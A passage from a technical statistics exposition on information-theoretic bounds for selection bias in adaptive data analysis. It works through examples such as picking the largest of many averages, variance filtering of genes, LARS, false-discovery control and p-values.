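The term E[σ_T²] is the average variance parameter of the estimates the analyst selects, which can be much higher than the average over all candidates. Suppose half of the thousand null averages have a standard error of 0.1 and the other half 0.2. The largest average almost always comes from the noisier half, so its expected value is about 0.61, the same as for the largest of 500 such averages. E[σ_T²] is therefore close to 0.04, the information usage is close to log 500, and the bound is 0.71. If we used 0.025, the average variance of all thousand candidates, the formula would give 0.56, which is less than the true bias of about 0.61.

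### Why only the candidate estimates count

An analyst's choice can depend heavily on the data without causing any bias. Suppose the dataset in the opening case also records each person's age in days, and age is unrelated to every measurement. The researcher adds up the 100 ages and uses the last three digits of the total to pick one of the thousand measurements. The data completely determine this choice, but the choice is independent of the noise in the averages, so the reported average is as likely to be too low as too high.

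The information usage is correctly zero here, but the mutual information between the choice and the whole dataset, I(T;D), is about 6.9 nats, the same as when the researcher picks the largest average. I(T;D) equals the entropy of T for every deterministic rule, so it does not distinguish a rule that selects on noise from one that ignores it.

The candidate estimates are computed from D, so I(T;φ) is at most I(T;D) by the data-processing inequality. A bound based on I(T;D) is therefore also valid, but in the example with ages it would allow a bias of 0.372 when there is none. The two quantities are equal when the choice depends on the data only through the candidate estimates, as it does when the researcher picks the largest. Xu and Raginsky use the mutual information with the whole training set when they study learning algorithms, because it is often easier to calculate.

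### From average bias to the error in a report

Selection bias is an average, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the researcher tosses a coin and reports the largest of the thousand averages if it lands heads and the smallest if it lands tails. The bias is zero, but the reported value is off by 0.32 on average. To rule out cases like this, we need to bound the absolute error |φ_T − μ_T| or its square.

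Russo and Zou prove that

E|φ_T − μ_T| ≤ σ + cσ √(2 I(T;φ)),

where c is a constant below 36. The first σ is there because even an estimate chosen in advance misses its true value by some amount. The bound shows how the error grows with information, but the constant makes it useless as a number. With c = 36 it allows an average error of 13.5 in the opening case, where the actual figure is 0.324.

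Xu and Raginsky replace it with

E|φ_T − μ_T| ≤ σ √(2 (I(T;φ) + log 2)),

which gives 0.390 in the opening case. Their method is to make the direction of the error part of the selection. Let R be +1 if the report is too high and −1 if it is too low, so that R(φ_T − μ_T) is the absolute error. The pair (T, R) then selects from a list of 2m candidates, made up of each estimate's error and its negative. The main theorem applies to this longer list, and adding a two-way choice increases the information by at most log 2. For the researcher with the coin, the information usage is log 1,000 − log 2, so the bound on her absolute error is 0.372. Xu and Raginsky's bound is smaller than Russo and Zou's, with c = 36, unless the information usage is below about 0.00001 nats.

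For squared error, Russo and Zou give

E[(φ_T − μ_T)²] ≤ σ² (1.25 + 10 I(T;φ)).

An intermediate inequality in their proof fails for small values of its parameter, but the result is correct and we can prove it more directly. For sub-Gaussian noise and any s between 0 and 1, the average of exp(s(φ_i − μ_i)²/(2σ²)) is at most 1/√(1 − s). Using s(φ_i − μ_i)²/(2σ²) as X in the Donsker–Varadhan formula, and averaging over the choices, gives

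E[(φ_T − μ_T)²] ≤ (σ²/s) · (2 I(T;φ) + log(1/(1 − s))).

Setting s = 0.2 gives σ²(1.12 + 10 I(T;φ)), which is slightly tighter than the published bound. A larger s gives a tighter bound when the information usage is high. In the opening case, the true root-mean-square error is 0.33, the published bound limits it to 0.84, and setting s = 0.94 limits it to 0.42.

### Why a small average does not protect every report

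Suppose a researcher usually reports a measurement she chose in advance, but in one study out of a hundred, picked at random, she searches all thousand null averages and reports the largest. Her average bias is 0.01 × 0.324, or 0.003, which is negligible next to a standard error of 0.1. Her information usage is about 0.01 × 6.91, or 0.069 nats, so the theorem limits her average bias to 0.037. But when she searches, her report is too high by 0.32 on average. Her chance of overstating the truth by more than 0.3 in any given study is about 0.87%, compared with 0.13% if she never searched.

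Xu and Raginsky derive a limit on how often such large errors occur. Suppose each candidate is an average of n independent observations with parameter σ, and the information usage is at most I. The probability of an error larger than α is at most β if the sample size is at least

n = (8σ²/α²) · (I/β + log(2/β)).

For an estimate chosen in advance, (2σ²/α²) · log(2/β) observations are enough. The important difference under selection is the term I/β, the information usage divided by the permitted failure probability. If information usage is fixed, making failures ten times rarer can take nearly ten times as many observations, whereas without selection it takes only a modest increase.

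The table applies these formulas to the opening case, with σ = 1 for each person, and counts errors above 0.3 as failures. The column for any choice among 1,000 candidates uses the union bound over all of them.

| Permitted failure probability | People needed, measurement chosen in advance | People needed, any choice among 1,000 | People needed, information usage of at most 6.91 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
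| 5% | 82 | 236 | 12,609 |
| 1% | 118 | 272 | 61,873 |
| 0.1% | 169 | 323 | about 615,000 |

For a known list of a thousand candidates, counting them gives a clearly better bound than using mutual information. The information bound in the last column is looser because it must hold for every selection rule with that average information usage, including rules that on rare occasions choose from far longer lists.

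The term I/β comes from Xu and Raginsky's proof. They imagine repeating the analysis on about 1/β independent datasets and selecting the one with the largest error. If each analysis had an error above α with probability greater than β, the probability that at least one did would exceed one half, so the largest error would be above α/2 on average. But the repeated analyses together reveal about I/β nats of information about the datasets, and selecting the worst adds at most log(2/β). Their lemma then bounds the average largest error, and with enough observations this bound falls below α/2, a contradiction.

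If the information usage is at most β log(2/β), where β is the failure probability, a sample eight times as large as an estimate chosen in advance would need is enough. This threshold is 0.18 nats for a failure probability of 5% and 0.053 nats for 1%. The occasional searcher's information usage is 0.069 nats, which is below the threshold at 5% but above it at 1%, the rate at which she searches.

*Learners that Use Little Information* (Bassily, Moran and colleagues, 2017) proves a similar limit for classifiers and shows that the dependence on 1/β is unavoidable. In its counterexample, the correct label is always 1, and an algorithm receives n training examples. The algorithm has a fixed list of roughly 2^n/n classifiers, each wrong on at least half of all possible inputs. If one of them is right on every training example, the algorithm returns it. Otherwise it returns the classifier that always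 outputs 1, which makes no errors.

The algorithm returns a bad classifier with a probability between 1/n and 4/n. That classifier has zero error on the training data but at least 50% error on new data. Identifying one classifier on the list takes about n bits, but the algorithm does so on only about one in n datasets, so the average information stays below a constant however large n is. A guarantee based on that average alone therefore can't show that the failure probability falls faster than 1/n.

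A finer measure separates rules that use a little information every time from those that occasionally use a lot. The information density of a particular report is the logarithm of P(T = i | φ)/P(T = i), which compares the probability of the choice given the estimates with its overall probability. Its average is the information usage. *Generalization Error Bounds via mth Central Moments of the Information Density* (2020) proves an inequality for learning algorithms that, for selection, becomes

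E[exp(λ(φ_T − μ_T) − λ²σ²/2 − density)] ≤ 1,

where σ is again the parameter of a single estimate. Applying Jensen's inequality to this expression and choosing the best λ gives the main theorem again. It can also give much better limits on large errors when the density varies little. If the researcher always picks the largest of the thousand null averages, the density is log 1,000 in every dataset. The inequality then limits the chance of overstating the truth by more than a to 1,000 exp(−a²/(2σ²)), the same as adding up the thousand separate probabilities.

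For the occasional searcher, the density is close to zero in 99 reports out of 100 and about 6.9 in the other, so its average is 0.069. A rule whose density never exceeded 0.069 could multiply the probability of any error by at most e^0.069, or 1.07. Its chance of overstating a null average by more than 0.3 would then be at most 0.145%, compared with 0.87% for the occasional searcher.

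## Where the bound is accurate and where it is loose

The bound is most accurate when an analyst reports the largest of many independent, normally distributed estimates. For m estimates with standard deviation σ, the bound on the bias is σ√(2 log m), which the true bias slowly approaches as m grows. The bound is 39% too high for ten estimates, 15% for a thousand, 11% for 10,000 and 8% for a million.

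The bound is also accurate for an analyst who reports one of the top m₀ of m estimates at random, provided m/m₀ is large. In this case it equals σ√(2 log(m/m₀)). Russo and Zou show this by dividing the candidates at random into m₀ equal groups and taking the largest estimate in each. The average of these maxima can't exceed the average of the top m₀ estimates, so the bias is at least the expected maximum of a single group. For the top 100 of a thousand null averages, groups of ten give a lower bound of 0.154, compared with a true bias of about 0.175 and an upper bound of 0.215. The lower and upper bounds converge only as the groups get larger, so if the analyst always reports from the top 10%, the true bias stays near 1.75 standard errors and the upper bound at 2.15, however many candidates there are.

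In most datasets the candidates have different true values, so some win more often than others. Russo and Zou prove a two-sided result for this case. If the estimates are independent normal variables with variance 1 and any true values, and T picks the largest, then

H(T)/8 − 2.5 ≤ E[(φ_T − μ_T)²] ≤ 10 H(T) + 1.5.

The theorem shows that the expected squared error grows in proportion to the entropy when the entropy is large, but its constants are too loose to give usable numbers. The lower limit is positive only when the entropy exceeds 20 nats, which requires at least 485 million candidates. For the thousand null averages, with error measured in standard errors, the theorem puts the expected squared error between −1.6 and 70.6, and the true value is 10.6.

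Entropy and squared error are related because a candidate with a low true value can be selected only if its noise is large, and large noise is improbable. Suppose we select the larger of two estimates, one that is always exactly 3 and one that is a standard normal variable with a true value of 0. We select the second with probability 0.00135, so the surprise of selecting it is log(1/0.00135), or 6.6 nats. Its squared error is then at least 9. If we raise the fixed value from 3 to a large x, the surprise grows like x²/2 and the squared error like x², so the expected squared error approaches twice the entropy.

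The bias in this example is 0.0044, while the main theorem with σ = 1 gives a bound of 0.143. The version for unequal noise gives a much tighter bound, 0.0053, because the analyst nearly always reports the estimate that has no noise.

### When one estimate selects another

The bound can also be large when there is no bias. Suppose we add one more null measurement to the opening case, and the researcher uses its average, φ_1, only to decide which of the other thousand to report. She divides the possible values of φ_1 into a thousand intervals of equal probability, one for each of the other measurements. The candidate estimates completely determine her choice, so the information usage is log(m − 1) = log 1,000, or 6.91 nats, and the bound allows a bias of up to 0.372. But φ_1 is independent of the average she reports, so the bias is zero.

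The proof loses this at the step that keeps only the selected estimate. Learning that measurement 417 was chosen reveals a lot about φ_1, so the divergence for the full set of estimates is log 1,000. It reveals nothing about the average of measurement 417 itself, so the divergence D_i for that estimate is zero. If we keep the D_i instead of replacing them with the information usage, we get

|E[φ_T − μ_T]| ≤ σ √(2 Σ p_i D_i), where D_i = D(φ_i given T = i ‖ φ_i),

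which is zero in this example. Russo and Zou recommend studying these individual divergences when the main bound has a gap.

Here the researcher could also get the right answer by removing φ_1 from the candidates, since she never reports it, but removing candidates doesn't always work. Suppose she splits the original thousand measurements into two halves and tosses a coin. On heads, the first average in one half determines which measurement she reports from the other half, and on tails the halves swap roles. She might now report any of the thousand, so she can't remove any of them. The information usage is log 500, or 6.21 nats, but the finer quantity and the bias are still zero.

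The finer quantity is harder to use in practice because calculating it requires knowing how the distribution of each estimate changes when the analyst selects it. If we knew that, we could usually calculate the bias directly. Mutual information is easier to bound because it can't exceed the entropy of the choice or the information in whatever the analyst saw.

### Heavier tails

The square-root formula requires sub-Gaussian noise. With σ = 1 and a thousand candidates it allows 3.7 standard deviations, but the longest of a thousand exponential waiting times exceeds the mean by about 6.5. Jiao and colleagues handle such cases with the cumulant generating function, the logarithm of E[exp(λX)] as a function of λ. If ψ(λ) is an upper limit on this function for the noise in every candidate, the argument behind the main theorem gives

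E[φ_T − μ_T] ≤ (I(T;φ) + ψ(λ)) / λ

for every positive λ where ψ is finite. We then choose the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest. For normal noise, ψ(λ) = λ²σ²/2, which leads back to σ√(2 I(T;φ)). For exponential waits with a mean of 1, ψ(λ) = −λ − log(1 − λ), and the best bound is the number t that solves t − log(1 + t) = I(T;φ). With 6.91 nats, t is 9.2, or 42% above the true bias. Averaging removes most of the difference from the normal case. If each candidate is the average of 100 waits, the bound is 0.42 and the true bias about 0.36.

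A common intermediate class is sub-exponential noise, which satisfies the sub-Gaussian inequality only when |λ| is below some limit 1/b. The published bounds for it disagree, so we derive the result here. The inequality above becomes

E[φ_T − μ_T] ≤ I/λ + λσ²/2, for 0 < λ < 1/b,

where I is the information usage. The right-hand side falls until λ = √(2I)/σ and rises after that. If this λ is below 1/b, we can use it and get the usual formula. Otherwise the right-hand side falls over the whole permitted range, and the best we can do is let λ approach 1/b. Therefore

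E[φ_T − μ_T] ≤ σ√(2I) if I ≤ σ²/(2b²), and

E[φ_T − μ_T] ≤ bI + σ²/(2b) otherwise.

Russo and Zou give the second line for all values of I, which is valid but allows a bias of σ²/(2b) even for a choice made in advance. Jiao and colleagues give both lines but swap the two denominators. Checking the units confirms the version here. Both σ and b have the units of the measurement and I has none, so the threshold for I must contain σ²/b² and the term added to the bias must contain σ²/b.

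The chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom, common in tests of association, is sub-exponential with σ = 2√n and b = 4, so the square-root formula holds up to n/8 nats of information. With 100 degrees of freedom, that range covers any choice among 250,000 statistics, but with ten it does not cover a choice among four equally likely ones.

When the information is above the threshold, the bound grows in proportion to it, and with exponential noise the bias can too. Russo and Zou consider an analyst who reports an estimate chosen at random from those above a high cutoff, or a default if there are none. If the noise is exponential with a mean of 1 and the default adds no bias of its own, her bias is at least H(T)/2 once the cutoff is high enough.

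With still heavier tails, E[exp(λX)] can be infinite for every positive λ. Jiao and colleagues mention data from e-commerce and natural language processing as examples. They then assume only that some moment of the noise is finite, so that (E|φ_i − μ_i|^r)^(1/r) is at most σ_r for some r > 1. In place of mutual information they use the average of

|P(T = i | φ)/P(T = i) − 1|^α, with α = r/(r − 1),

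over independent draws of T and φ. The bias is at most σ_r times this average raised to the power 1/α. When r = 2, so that only the variance is known to be finite, this is at most σ_2 √(m − 1). For larger r it is at most m^(1/r) σ_r, times a constant below 2.

A lottery shows that the limit for r = 2 can't be improved. Suppose exactly one of m tickets wins, and we scale the payouts so that each ticket has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The winning ticket then pays √(m − 1), so reporting the largest payout overstates that ticket's true mean by exactly this amount, or 31.6 standard deviations for a thousand tickets. Jiao and colleagues also give an example of independent estimates with power-law tails, where the bias grows like m^(1/r), apart from a logarithmic factor. With r = 4, twenty times as many candidates can roughly double the bias, which is a much steeper rise than with normal noise.

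This first moment bound has two weaknesses. It can be infinite when r is below 2, and it may give no credit for a predictable choice. If the estimates determine T and every candidate has some chance of winning, the bound for r = 2 is σ_2 √(m − 1) even if one candidate wins 99% of the time. Jiao, Han and Weissman (2017), in *Generalizations of Maximal Inequalities to Arbitrary Selection Rules*, correct both problems. For r = 2 their new bound is

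|E[φ_T − μ_T]| ≤ σ_2 √(m (1 − Σ p_i²)),

which is zero when the choice is certain. If one of a thousand candidates wins 99% of the time and the others share the remaining 1%, it allows 4.5 standard deviations instead of 31.6. The same choice has an entropy of about 0.13 nats, so if the noise were known to be sub-Gaussian with σ equal to its standard deviation, the main theorem would allow only 0.5.

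### Separating the selection rule from the data

Information usage depends on both the selection rule and the distribution of the data, which makes it hard to say that one rule is safer than another in general. Issa and Gastpar (2018), in *Computable Bounds on the Exploration Bias*, introduce measures that separate the two. The one that Issa, Esposito and Gastpar, in *Strengthened Information-theoretic Bounds on the Generalization Error*, use again is

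J∞ = ½ Σ_i (max P(T = i | φ) − min P(T = i | φ)),

where the maximum and minimum are over all possible values of the estimates. The bias is at most J∞ times the largest mean absolute deviation among the candidates. J∞ depends only on the rule, and the mean absolute deviation depends only on the data.

With two candidates, J∞ is 1 for a rule that always reports the larger and 0.5 for a rule that reports the larger three times out of four, so the second rule's bound is half as large, whatever the noise. For independent normal noise and equal true values, the bounds are 0.80σ and 0.40σ, and the true biases are 0.56σ and 0.28σ. The mutual information bounds are looser here, at 1.18σ and 0.51σ.

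The advantage disappears with more candidates. For a rule that always picks the largest, J∞ is m/2, and the mutual-information bound is lower when there are five or more null candidates. With a thousand candidates in the opening case, the J∞ bound on the bias is 40, while the true bias is 0.324. Because J∞ doesn't depend on the distribution of the data, it doesn't fall when one candidate is clearly the best.

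### Max-information and the worst case

Mutual information is the average of the information density, log(P(T = i | φ)/P(T = i)), while max-information is its largest possible value. If the max-information is k nats, any event is at most e^k times as likely as it would be if the choice and the data were independent. Approximate max-information relaxes this limit by excluding outcomes with a total probability of at most β and adding β to the limit. Dwork and colleagues apply these measures to the whole dataset and an algorithm's output, and require the limit to hold for every distribution of datasets.

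A limit on max-information protects against rare errors much better than the same limit on mutual information. Suppose an error has a one-in-a-million chance when an analyst picks her question in advance. If she instead picks it after seeing an output with a max-information of 10 bits, the chance is at most 1,024 in a million, or about 0.1%. If we know only that the mutual information is 10 bits, an inequality in Smith's survey limits the chance to 55%. Issa and colleagues derive a sharper inequality, which also gives 55% here but improves more on the older one when there is little information. When the mutual information is zero, the older inequality still allows a 5% chance, while theirs gives the correct one in a million.

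Russo and Zou object that max-information can increase when a selection becomes safer. In their example, one candidate has a positive true value, the other m − 1 have a true value of zero, and the analyst reports the largest estimate. The estimates determine the choice, so the information density is log(1/P(T = i)), which is highest for the least likely winners. If the candidate with the real effect loses with probability P, each of the others wins with probability P/(m − 1), so the max-information is log((m − 1)/P) whenever the real effect is at least zero. A stronger effect lowers P and so raises the max-information. The table shows the opening case with a real effect in one of the thousand measurements.

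| True effect | How often that measurement wins | Information usage (nats) | Max-information (nats) | Bias | Bound from information usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 6.91 | 6.91 | 0.324 | 0.372 |
| 0.3 | 41% | 4.74 | 7.44 | 0.232 | 0.308 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 0.54 | 9.92 | 0.027 | 0.104 |
| 0.7 | 99.97% | 0.004 | 15.2 | 0.0002 | 0.009 |

Max-information is a poor measure of average bias here because it moves in the opposite direction from that bias, but it is meant to protect against the worst case. When the true effect is 0.5, the researcher still reports a null measurement in about one dataset out of twenty, and then overstates it by 0.35 on average. Max-information reflects these errors, which the small average bias hides. It is also meant to certify an algorithm before anyone knows the distribution of the data or what the analyst will do. Picking the largest estimate can't be certified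 this way, because a strong enough effect makes its max-information arbitrarily large.

The approximate version removes some of the strange behaviour. With a true effect of 0.5 and β = 5%, we can ignore every dataset in which a null measurement wins, and the approximate max-information is at most about 0.05 nats. Russo and Zou show that it can still rise with the effect when β is too small for us to ignore those datasets. Issa and colleagues also use maximal leakage, which for selection is log Σ_i max P(T = i | φ) and equals log 1,000 in every row of the table. This guarantees that selection multiplies the probability of an error by at most 1,000, which is the union bound.

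### Limiting information usage with only one dataset

An analyst sees one dataset and makes one choice. Information usage depends on what she would have chosen with other datasets, so she can't observe it. She can only limit it, by counting, simulation or added noise.

Counting gives the simplest limit, which is log m, or log M if she learned only one of M possible messages from the data. This limit requires no knowledge of the distribution, but it does not fall when the choice is predictable or unrelated to the noise.

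Simulation can account for predictability. In the bootstrap, the analyst creates new datasets by sampling records from her own with replacement, repeats the selection on each, and counts how often each candidate is selected. Russo and Zou use the bootstrap to estimate information usage for least angle regression, an automatic method for choosing the variables in a regression. Because they generated the data themselves, they could compare the estimates with the true bias, and both fell as the signal grew stronger. The method requires a selection rule that a computer can repeat, so it doesn't apply to Bob's exploration unless he can write down what he would have done with other plots.

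Even for a rule that a computer can repeat, the bootstrap can underestimate the entropy. It treats the observed averages as true values, so measurements whose averages were high by chance in the original data tend to win again. We can use the main theorem to see how much this matters in the opening case. Resampling adds about as much noise as the original averages contain, so the winner's average in a resampled dataset is about √2 × 0.324 = 0.458. Half of that, 0.229, comes from noise in the original data. A bias of 0.229 requires at least 2.6 nats of information about the original averages, so at most 4.3 of the 6.9 nats remain as uncertainty about which measurement wins. An analyst who used this bootstrap entropy in the theorem would get a limit of at most 0.29 on average, which is below the true bias of 0.324.

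Adding noise to what the analyst sees avoids this problem, because whoever adds the noise knows how much there is. If an estimate is normal with variance σ₁² and she sees it only after someone adds independent normal noise with variance σ₂², Russo and Zou show that she learns

½ log(1 + σ₁²/σ₂²)

nats about it. For estimates that are not normal, they prove an upper limit of σ₁²/σ₂². Suppose an analyst sees ten independent averages from the opening case, each with added noise as large as its standard error, and nothing else from the data. She learns at most 10 × ½ log 2 = 3.5 nats, so her average bias is at most 0.26, even if she then chooses among a million candidates by a rule she can't describe. But if she saw all thousand averages this way, the limit would be 347 nats, far more than the 6.9 from counting. The noise would have to be about 8.5 times the standard error before it gave a better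 limit than counting the thousand candidates.

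## Bias from common ways of exploring data

Calculating information usage exactly requires knowing the distribution of the data, but we can often tell from a procedure's structure whether it uses a lot of information or a little. We can do this by asking what each step reveals about the noise in the estimates that the analyst might report.

### Filtering by variance

Biologists who measure thousands of genes or other markers often discard those that barely vary between samples, because a near-constant reading may come from a faulty measurement or an inactive gene. Suppose an analyst keeps the marker with the highest sample variance and reports its average. Russo and Zou show that this causes no bias if the observations are independent and normally distributed. The sample mean and sample variance of normal data are independent, so the variances contain no information about the errors in the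 averages. Her information usage is zero, even though the data completely determine her choice.

The sample mean and sample variance of independent observations from a single distribution are independent only if that distribution is normal, as *Dependence or Independence of the Sample Mean and Variance* notes. In general, their covariance is μ₃/n, according to Zhang's *Covariance of Sample Mean and Sample Standard Deviation*, where n is the sample size and μ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean. When data have a long right tail, μ₃ is positive, and a few very large values raise both the sample mean and the sample variance. A filter for high variance therefore tends to select averages that are too high.

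For exponential waiting times, Zhang's formulas give a correlation of about 0.71 between the sample mean and the sample standard deviation in large samples. If a thousand markers all have the same exponential distribution and the samples are very large, picking the marker with the highest average would give a bias of 3.24 standard errors. The marker with the highest variance has an average that is too high by about 0.71 × 3.24 = 2.3 standard errors.

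If the data are symmetric, the bias is zero, because a mirror-image dataset is equally likely and has the same variances but opposite errors. A marker's average and variance can still be dependent. If the data have heavy tails, an outlier raises a marker's variance and pulls its average up or down, so the markers that pass the filter have larger errors than usual in both directions.

Researchers usually filter their data before running tests. Bourgon, Gentleman and Huber (2010), in *Independent filtering increases detection power for high-throughput experiments*, compared gene activity in 37 leukaemia patients with a particular mutation and 42 patients without visible chromosomal abnormalities. They removed the genes with the lowest variance across all 79 patients and ran a t-test on each of the rest. This raised the number of discoveries by up to 50%, because the filter left fewer tests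 to correct for and mostly removed genes that did not differ between the groups. By comparison, removing half of the 12,625 genes at random cut discoveries roughly in half.

For normally distributed data, the t-statistic of a gene with no real difference is independent of its overall variance, so this filter does not produce extra false positives in individual tests. It can still bias the estimated differences, because the overall variance includes the squared difference between the group averages. A gene with a real difference is therefore more likely to pass if chance has exaggerated that difference.

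The test is also invalid if an analyst keeps genes whose average is high in at least one of the two groups. The genes that pass this filter will show large differences between groups more often than the test assumes, even when no difference is real. The variance filter itself fails with limma, a software package that estimates each gene's variance partly from the other genes, because the filter removes many low-variance genes. Van Iterson, Boer and Menezes (2010), in *Filtering, FDR and power*, state that, in general, the correction for multiple testing is biased unless the filter removes null genes with equal probability whatever their p-values.

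### Selecting on partly related statistics

Many selections fall between the two extremes, using statistics ψ that are related to the candidate estimates φ but not identical to them. The data-processing inequality says that the choice can't carry more information about φ than about ψ. It gives no credit for a weak relationship between the two. A strong data-processing inequality does, through a number η between 0 and 1 such that

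I(T;φ) ≤ η · I(T;ψ)

for every rule that selects using ψ and has no other access to φ. The bound on the bias becomes σ√(2η I(T;ψ)). The value of η depends on how ψ and φ are related, and we can calculate it without knowing the selection rule.

If someone reports a yes-or-no answer and gets it wrong with probability δ, then η = (1 − 2δ)². For the friend who misreports the parity of a die a quarter of the time, η is 0.25, so the report contains at most 0.17 of the 0.69 nats in the parity. The exact figure was 0.13. When ψ and φ are jointly normal, η is the square of their correlation. The correlation of 0.71 for exponential data therefore halves the information, and the bound for the variance filter is 2.6 standard errors, while the true bias is 2.3.

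An analyst may also explore k of n observations and then estimate with all n, in which case Russo and Zou give η = k/n. Suppose the researcher in the opening case picks the measurement with the largest average among the first 25 people, then reports its average over all 100. The average among the first 25 exceeds the true value by 0.65 on average, but those people make up a quarter of the final sample, so the bias is 0.162. The bound is 0.1 × √(2 × ¼ × 6.91) = 0.186. The bias and the bound are both half as large as when she selected on the full sample.

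This factor holds for averages of normal data. Russo and Zou state it for any estimate computed from the full dataset, which is too general. An estimate could depend only on the 25 people she looked at, and then she would learn everything about its noise from her partial view.

### Plots and clusters

A plot can affect an analyst's choice only through what she takes from it, even if it displays every data point. Russo and Zou give the example of an analyst who runs a clustering algorithm, which sorts data points into groups, and notes only the number of clusters, K. If her later choices depend on the data only through K, her information usage is at most the entropy of K. Suppose the data are so clearly structured that the algorithm finds three clusters in 99% of datasets, and two or four in 0.5% each. The entropy is then 0.06 nats, and the bias is at most 0.35 standard errors. If K were equally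 likely to be any number from one to ten, the limit would be 2.1 standard errors.

The limit no longer applies if the analyst also uses each point's cluster assignment. Bourgon and colleagues describe an analyst who ignores the real group labels, sorts the samples into two clusters, keeps the genes that differ most between the clusters, and tests those genes for a difference between the real groups. This filter can bias the tests even though it doesn't use the labels. If many genes really differ between the groups, the clusters will nearly match the groups, and she will in effect have tested every gene and kept only the most extreme results.

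Suppose each person's measurements follow a multivariate normal distribution, so that the sample averages are independent of the sample correlations. Bob chose his time interval from a plot of average expression, so that choice used no information about the noise in his correlations. Dropping genes with low average expression wouldn't have used any either. He used such information only when he picked the largest of 1,000 correlations, and then at most log 1,000 = 6.9 nats. Alice picked the largest of 2,000, which can use up to 7.6 nats. If no gene is related to weight, a correlation across 1,000 people has a standard error of about 0.032, so the bound on the bias is 0.118 for Bob and 0.123 for Alice.

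Bob may therefore have slightly less bias than Alice, although he explored the data and she fixed her question in advance. Correcting for all 6,000 of his candidates would have implied the opposite. Real expression data are rarely exactly normal, so his first two steps probably used some information. They would have used much more if he had looked at plots of gene expression against weight.

### Picking the largest when one effect is real

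In the earlier comparison with max-information, a stronger real effect lowered both the bias and the bound. Russo and Zou found the same pattern when they simulated 1,000 independent normal estimates with a standard error of 1, using 1,000 runs at each setting. One estimate had a true value between 1 and 4, the rest had a true value of zero, and the analyst reported the largest. Calculating the values for the same set-up gives:

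| True value of the one real effect | How often it wins | Bias | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 12% | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 41% | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 76% | 1.1 | 2.1 |

A real effect of one or two standard errors hardly reduces the bias, because the largest of 999 null estimates is usually above three standard errors. The bias falls quickly once the real effect approaches that maximum.

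As the signal grows, the bound falls more slowly than the bias, and at a signal of 4 it is nearly twice the bias. Most of this gap comes from the final averaging step in the proof, which added nothing when all the candidates were equally likely to win. At a signal of 4, the winning estimate is about 0.4 too high if it is the real effect and about 3.4 too high if it is a null. The average overstatement is 1.1, but the proof uses the square root of the average squared overstatement, which is 1.7.

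### Least Angle Regression

Least Angle Regression, or LARS, builds a regression model by adding features one at a time. It starts with the feature most correlated with the outcome and increases that feature's coefficient until a second feature is equally correlated with what remains unexplained. It then moves both coefficients together until a third feature is equally correlated, and continues in the same way. Each step selects the feature with the largest of many noisy correlations, and each selection depends on all the earlier selections.

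Russo and Zou tested LARS on artificial data with 100 observations and 1,000 features, all independent normal variables. Twenty features affected the outcome, with coefficients of 0.04, 0.06 or 0.08 in the three settings. The noise in the outcome had a variance of 0.1, so these features together explained about 24%, 42% or 56% of the outcome's variance. Individually, their effects were weak, because a coefficient estimated for one feature at a time has a standard error of about 0.032. Even the strongest effects were only 2.5 standard errors from zero, and LARS had to distinguish them from 980 features with no effect.

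For each feature that LARS selected, Russo and Zou regressed the outcome on that feature alone and compared the coefficient with the one they would have obtained without noise in the outcome. The bias and the bootstrap estimate of the bound both fell as the effects grew stronger. Their averages per feature also fell as LARS selected more features. Reporting the top 100 of the thousand null averages, instead of only the top one, likewise reduces the bias.

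The experiment supports the theory's predictions about direction for a procedure too complicated to analyse by hand. It measures only the error from noise in the outcome. With 100 observations and 1,000 features, some null features correlate with the real ones by chance, and the comparison counts the resulting coefficients as true. The plotted bound relies on the bootstrap, so it is an approximation, not a guaranteed limit.

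### Estimating effects after false-discovery control

Researchers who test thousands of hypotheses often control the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected proportion of false positives among the results they select. In the usual procedure, developed by Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, the researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest t for which the t-th p-value is at most qt/m, and selects the first t results. With 1,000 tests and an FDR limit of q = 5%, for example, the cutoff for the tenth-smallest p-value is 0.0005. This limits the expected share of false positives, but the estimated sizes of the selected effects are still too large on average.

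Russo and Zou bound this bias using the procedure's error rates. As before, T is a random draw from the selected results. Let α be the expected fraction of null effects that the procedure selects, and β the expected fraction of real effects that it misses. Then

I(T;φ) ≤ FDR · log(1/α) + (1 − FDR) · log(1/(1 − β)) + h + ξ,

where h is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome whose probability equals the FDR.

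The term h covers the information about whether the result drawn is a false discovery. If the result is a real effect, the data narrow the possibilities from all real effects to the fraction 1 − β that the procedure found, which contributes log(1/(1 − β)) nats. If it is a false discovery, the data narrow them from all null effects to the fraction α, which contributes log(1/α) nats. The last term, ξ, allows for error rates that vary between datasets, and it is small when there are many candidates and the rates vary little. It is finite only if we exclude datasets in which the procedure selects no null effects or no real ones. Russo and Zou's printed formula includes these datasets, but the proof works without them.

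Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 measurements have a real effect, and a procedure finds 80% of these with an FDR of 5%. It selects 8,000 real effects and about 421 of the 90,000 null ones, so α is about 0.5%. The information usage is at most 0.68 nats, apart from ξ, and the average bias is at most about 1.2 standard errors. If the noise is normal, all real effects have the same size, and the procedure selects everything above a cutoff, the true average bias is 0.48 standard errors. For comparison, the bound for reporting the largest of 100,000 null estimates is 4.8 standard errors.

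The bound rises as the procedure becomes less reliable. If the procedure finds only 20% of the real effects and half of its discoveries are false, the information usage can be up to 3.4 nats. The bound on the bias is then 2.6 standard errors, and the true bias under the same assumptions is 1.9. These bounds apply to the average bias over all selected results. Among the 421 false discoveries in the first example, the estimates are on average 2.9 standard errors too high.

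### Small p-values

Selection also distorts p-values. When there is no effect, a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it is below 0.05 in 5% of datasets. An analyst who runs five independent tests and reports the smallest p-value has a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of reporting one below 0.05.

To bound this probability for any selection rule, Russo and Zou replace each p-value with an indicator that is 1 if the p-value is below some cutoff ε and 0 otherwise. The average of each indicator is ε, and the chance that the reported p-value falls below the cutoff is the average of the selected indicator, so the main theorem applies. An indicator that is rarely 1 has a small sub-Gaussian parameter, and the result is

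P(p_T < ε) ≤ ε + √( I(T;Z_ε) / log(1/(2ε)) ),

where p_T is the reported p-value and Z_ε is the full list of indicators.

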